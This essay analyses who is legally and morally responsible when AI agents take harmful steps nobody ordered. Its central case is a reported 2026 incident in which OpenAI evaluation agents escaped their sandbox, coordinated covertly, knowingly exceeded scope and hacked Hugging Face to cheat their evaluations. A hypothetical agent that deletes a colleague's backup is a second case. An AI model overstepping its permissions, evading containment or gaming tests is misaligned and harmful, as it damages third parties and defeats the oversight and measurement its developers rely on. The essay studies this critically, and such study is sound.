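The agents also had reason to know that they shouldn't carry out the attack. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then mentioned the goal. This is unusually direct evidence of purpose, although the investigators had to rely on AI models to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long records, and found these models unreliable and sometimes too charitable towards the agents.

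OpenAI's technical report calls the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident a "warning shot" and refers to dangerous actions "that no human directed". These descriptions are consistent with the investigators' findings, because the break-in was a means for the agents but a by-product for OpenAI, which wanted to measure hacking skill. The break-in worked against that purpose, since a score obtained by cheating doesn't measure skill at the task.

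California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew its models often take destructive steps to complete their tasks, and has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

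Version A of the backup case, in which an agent deletes a colleague's backup to make room for a build, has the same structure on a small scale. If the user's employer chose the agent and installed it on the shared computer, the colleague can complain to the user, the developer or the employer. Each can truthfully say that they never wanted her backup deleted.

### Does intention pass down from whoever set the goal?

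One answer is that the people who set a goal are also responsible for the steps taken to reach it. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that every machine learning system starts with an objective that a human chose. Other people then choose the training data, decide where to deploy the system and with what safeguards, give it instructions, and either monitor it for harm or fail to. On this view, what the system does is a composite of all these people's intentions.

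Hilbert applies this to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI disabled safety controls and gave the agents the goal of scoring well, and the agents concluded that hacking another company would help. Hilbert thinks that when a system behaves unexpectedly in pursuit of a goal someone gave it, this "deepens" that person's responsibility. In support, Hilbert quotes Anscombe's principle that you intend the means you take to your chosen end.

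But Anscombe was writing about the means *you* take. The terror bomber intends the deaths because they are part of his own plan. Nobody at OpenAI planned to break into Hugging Face or believed that it would help the evaluation. If someone had guaranteed in advance that Hugging Face's systems would be compromised, OpenAI would have had the same reason to run its tests, so it didn't intend the break-in under Ward and colleagues' definition of intention. The same goes for the developer in version A.

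Hilbert can reply that the theory requires only that somebody's deliberate decisions made this category of harm a foreseeable risk. Nobody needs to have intended the particular harm, and people rarely do. Hilbert compares developers to people who make dice. Someone who makes a die with only one possible result knows how it will land. Someone who makes an ordinary die has chosen the range of results but not any particular roll, and a language model is like a die with an enormous number of sides. The less specific the intention, the more a person's responsibility depends on what they knew or should have known about the bad results.

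This reply is reasonable, but it gives intention a smaller role. We now use intention to identify whose decisions to examine, and foreseeability to determine how much each person has to answer for. In the Hugging Face case, it is easy to identify whose decisions to examine because OpenAI trained the main model, wrote the evaluation settings, built the sandbox and did the monitoring. OpenAI also found that one of the training runs behind the research model had rewarded complex forms of cheating, which taught the model to cheat even though nobody wanted that.

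Responsibility is harder to divide in the backup case. The developer rewarded finished builds and gave no weight to other people's files, the employer gave the agent permission to delete them, and the user started a large build on a full disk. Hilbert would divide liability according to how much each party's decisions shaped the harm, but concedes that the shares are hard to prove. One model Hilbert suggests is the American law on cleaning up polluted sites, which makes polluters pay and requires them to show that they owe less if they want to reduce their share.

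### Holding people to a standard of care

Chiappetta and Mahari worry that if liability depends on human intentions, there may be no one to hold liable. The developer may lack the state of mind that the law requires, the user may be too far removed from the decision, and the system can't bear legal duties.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, see a similar danger. They argue that AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do, so rules that depend on intention might let people use AI without being liable for what it does. They propose objective standards, such as whether somebody took reasonable care, and would apply them to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, since the programs aren't the responsible actors. In copyright, for example, they would ask whether the company had made enough effort to reduce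 the risk of infringement, instead of arguing about each infringing output. If it had, its practices would count as fair use.

Under such a standard, a judge would ask whether a reasonably careful company would have tested these models this way. It wouldn't matter why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's point that other labs have the same problem would be relevant but not decisive, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time.

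Foreseeability depends on how one describes the harm, as it does when a model memorises a book. Probably nobody at OpenAI expected hundreds of agents to attack Hugging Face to learn about a check that didn't exist. But OpenAI's own timeline records that in May, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed had used somebody else's exposed login to search for it on Hugging Face. If the question is whether agents with impossible tasks might misuse other people's systems, California has good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen it. Negligence law asks about the kind of harm, which favours the broader description. (California hasn't brought a negligence claim. It is suing under the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.)

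In a later case, Learned Hand, the judge who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, suggested that failing to take a precaution is careless if the precaution costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. We can apply this formula to the backup. Suppose the agent destroys somebody else's file in one of every 500 builds on a full disk, and an average file costs $5,000 to recreate. The expected loss is then $10 per build. If preventing the agent from changing any file that doesn't belong to the user costs $1 per build, the employer should take that precaution.

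The formula gives the same result for version B, where the build overwrites the backup by accident, because the restriction would have prevented that too. But a bigger disk would have saved the backup only in version A, so whether the loss was a deliberate step or a by-product still affects which precautions would have worked.

Ayres and Balkin's premise may be out of date. In 2024 they limited it to the AI agents "we currently have". Two years later, the agents that attacked Hugging Face divided up the work, gave each other assignments and wrote out their reasons. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) draw on experiments in which AI agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular rule.

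But objective standards work even if the premise is false. A court can ask the same questions about the sandbox and the monitoring whether the agents meant to break into Hugging Face or stumbled in. Their weakness is that the victim of a careful company gets nothing. If OpenAI had taken every reasonable precaution and the agents had still got out, Hugging Face would have had to bear its own losses.

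### What the developer knew

A third approach requires a guilty state of mind in the developer, but the developer need not have aimed at the harm. Hal Ashton, a researcher on AI and law, has written definitions of direct and oblique intent that could apply to an algorithm. Oblique intent or recklessness can also apply to the people who built and ran it.

OpenAI's two accounts of the incident describe several signs of trouble that came before the attack.

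| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incidents didn't realise how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
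| 5 July | Agents had gained administrator control of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |

The attack on Hugging Face began within days. Nobody seems to have been virtually certain that it would happen, which rules out oblique intent. Recklessness is easier to argue. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company "missed and failed to act on" several of them. Ignoring a sign may be reckless, because it involves noticing the risk, but missing one is careless at most.

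According to OpenAI, the knowledge was also spread across different people. The on-call staff knew about the message board but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the tests. The leaders who later dealt with the damage didn't understand what the agents had been telling each other. The company had most of the relevant facts in its records, but perhaps no single person put them together and decided to take the risk.

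Opaque systems make knowledge even harder to prove. Yavar Bathaee argued in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology* in 2018 that legal tests of intent and causation fail when nobody can tell how an AI system reaches its decisions. A developer who can't predict what a system will do may be unable to foresee the harm, and so may lack a guilty state of mind.

The best reply is that recklessness requires awareness of a risk, not a prediction of the harm. Someone who fires a gun into a dark house doesn't know whether anyone is inside, and this ignorance is part of what makes the shot reckless. OpenAI ran these evaluations because it didn't yet know what the models could do. OpenAI can argue that somebody has to test dangerous abilities before a model is released, so some risk is justified. That is a good reason to run the tests, but a much weaker reason to run them in a sandbox from which agents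 had recently escaped.

The knowledge approach can also find intent in too many cases. Suppose the developer in version A knows from its own tests that the agent deletes somebody else's file in one of every 1,000 builds, and customers run 10,000 builds a day. The developer should expect about ten deletions a day. The probability of at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, so it is virtually certain that *somebody* will lose a file today. If this amounts to oblique intent, then every large car manufacturer also intends road deaths, since it is virtually certain that somebody will die in a crash involving one of its cars.

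Recklessness avoids this result because it covers only unjustifiable risks. A car manufacturer can point to the benefits of driving and to its safety features. The developer would have to explain why it didn't stop the agent from deleting other people's files, when stopping it might have been easy. The same would apply to version B if the developer knew that builds sometimes overwrite files.

### If the agent were an employee

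Employers often have to pay for harm their employees cause, even if they hired and supervised them carefully and told them not to do what caused the harm. If a delivery driver speeds to finish a round on time and hits a cyclist, the employer is liable for the driver's negligence, but it usually isn't liable if the driver takes the van to burgle a house. In the *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the version of this rule is that an employee's act falls outside the job if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

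Of the four approaches, this one depends most directly on what the agent was trying to do, but what matters is the purpose of the conduct, not of the harm. Deleting the backup in version A and running the build in version B both serve the assigned work, so the employer that installed the agent would be liable either way. The result would change only if the agent acted for a purpose of its own, for example by deleting the backup to make itself harder to replace.

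The Hugging Face attack may not have served the assigned work, even though the agents were trying to pass OpenAI's evaluation. They were like an employee who has to take a test at work and breaks into the examiner's office to find out how it is marked. The employee wants to pass, but the employer wants to know what the employee can do, and the burglary makes that harder to find out. The burglary would never have happened without the test, but it isn't clear that it serves any purpose of the employer.

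OpenAI says that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and looked for access and information useful to the group. Wijk and colleagues found that agents would risk failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. These agents were no longer trying to pass their own tests, though they may still have been helping other agents pass theirs.

A broader version of the employment rule deals with this better. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken coastguard sailor returning to his ship turned valves on the dry dock where the ship was being repaired, flooding and damaging the dock. He wasn't trying to serve the coastguard, but a federal appeals court held the government liable because the damage arose from a risk characteristic of its activities. Similarly, giving persistent agents impossible hacking tasks carries a characteristic risk that they will go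 to extreme lengths to cheat. Under this version of the rule, though, liability no longer depends on what the agents were aiming at.

A more basic objection is that an AI agent isn't an employee. An employer is normally liable for a wrong committed by another person, but an AI agent isn't a person and has no legal duties to breach. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. But these have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents have no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human fills that role. Rajagopalan concludes that making them legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient.

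Gervais and Nay also think that the law need not treat AI agents as legal persons. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, they separate an agent's status from how the law attributes its conduct. A court could attribute an agent's actions to a developer, deployer or user without deciding that the agent has any rights or duties. It could ask whether a human employee would have committed a wrong by doing the same thing. An employee who deleted a colleague's only backup to make room for a build might well have committed one.

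The analogy also leaves open whose employee the agent is. Hilbert notes that agency law works well between an agent and the company that deploys it, but may not reach the company that trained it. OpenAI both trained and deployed the agent, so this gap doesn't matter for Hugging Face. In the backup case, the colleague could hold her employer liable when the fault lay in how the developer had trained the agent. The alleged agent may also be the company that sells the software rather than the software itself. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal judge ruled in 2024 that job applicants could pursue a claim that Workday, which sells hiring software, had acted as an agent of the employers that used it.

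The employment approach is clearly better than a standard of care for a victim who only wants compensation, because she doesn't have to prove that the company could have prevented the harm or that anybody there knew about the risk.

### When nobody's purpose matters

Strict product liability has the same advantage and doesn't depend on the agent's purposes. A revised EU directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether or not it is built into a physical device. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

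Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the product might change if it can continue to learn after its release. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. That comes close to describing a harmful step that nobody ordered. An agent that destroys other people's files is just as unsafe when it does so to make room as when it does so by accident, so the directive should treat versions A and B the same way.

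However, only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company like Hugging Face couldn't use it. The attack also happened too early for the directive to apply, and the research model behind most of it was never on the market. The directive covers the destruction of data, but not of data used for professional purposes. The colleague might therefore have a claim if her backup contained family photographs, but not if it contained work files.

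Manufacturers also have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time couldn't have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict it. After July 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known that agents may break rules to finish a task.

Most individuals might be unable to prove a defect in a complex model, so the directive allows courts to presume one in some circumstances, for example when proof would be excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The manufacturer can then try to rebut the presumption. Hilbert recommends something similar for American law, which is less settled. At least one American court has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product, while most have looked at individual design features. American courts also often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, which makes a design defect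 claim resemble a negligence claim.

### Crime, punishment and blame

Purpose matters much more in criminal law. *'Warning shots' for AI* (2026), from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the attack as the first known case where a company lost control of its AI systems so badly that they did something that would have been a serious felony for a human. That raises the question of who committed the felony.

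The main American statute on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, distinguishes between several states of mind. One offence covers people who intentionally access a protected computer without permission and recklessly cause damage, and a more serious one covers those who intentionally cause the damage. If a team of humans had done what the agents did, they would have intended the access, because they couldn't have looked for information about the scorer without it. They wouldn't have needed to damage anything, so the damage would have been a side effect. The distinction between means and side effects could therefore determine which offence they had committed.

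If we replace the humans with the agents, nobody can be charged with either offence, because the agents aren't legal persons and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. But a user who tells an agent to get into a competitor's computer does intend the access, and can't escape responsibility by saying that the agent carried it out. The problem arises only when no human wanted the harmful step, which will become more common as agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. *Law-Following AI* (2025) considers how to design agents that obey the law in the first place.

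Prosecutors could still charge people with crimes that require only recklessness or negligence, where such crimes exist. But it would be a mistake to treat a careless company as if it had intended a burglary. People understand a conviction for an intentional crime to mean that somebody chose to do wrong, and in this case nobody at the company did.

Punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim, depend partly on purpose. In California, a claimant can obtain them by proving malice, which means either an intention to injure or despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. A defendant who foresaw harm without intending it can therefore be made to pay them. Hilbert reports that a jury in a case about social media design awarded punitive damages against Meta and Google after finding that they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", a finding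 that did not require either company to have wanted its young users to suffer.

To get punitive damages against a corporation in California, the claimant must also show that an officer, director or managing agent was involved, for example by knowing about the conduct and approving it. This would matter if Hugging Face ever asked for punitive damages, because the on-call staff who let the June evaluation continue probably don't count as managing agents, and OpenAI says its leaders hadn't grasped what was happening. The requirement doesn't affect California's lawsuit, which asks for civil penalties and court orders instead.

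Moral blame is less clear. People at OpenAI may deserve blame for taking too little care, but they didn't use Hugging Face as a means to an end. Quinn objects that the terror bomber treats his victims as available for his purposes, and that objection applies to the agents' plan, not to OpenAI's. But blaming the agents would probably achieve little, since they have no duties to breach and can't pay compensation.

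A developer's position can change once it learns what its agents do. Suppose two companies discover that their agents delete other people's files to make room for builds. Both leave the reward unchanged, one because retraining would be expensive and the other because the deletions help more builds finish, which raises the completion rate it advertises. The first company still tolerates the deletions as a side effect, while the second now uses them as a means of selling its product. Roughley would say that the two are equally responsible if they were equally sure of the harm. Anyone who accepts Quinn's argument will think the second company has done something worse, even though the people who lose files to the first are no better off.

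OpenAI says it has isolated the research model, delayed some training runs and increased its work on preventing this kind of behaviour. That is evidence that it doesn't want its agents to cheat in this way, but it has no bearing on whether the staff who saw the message board in May and June should have stopped the tests.
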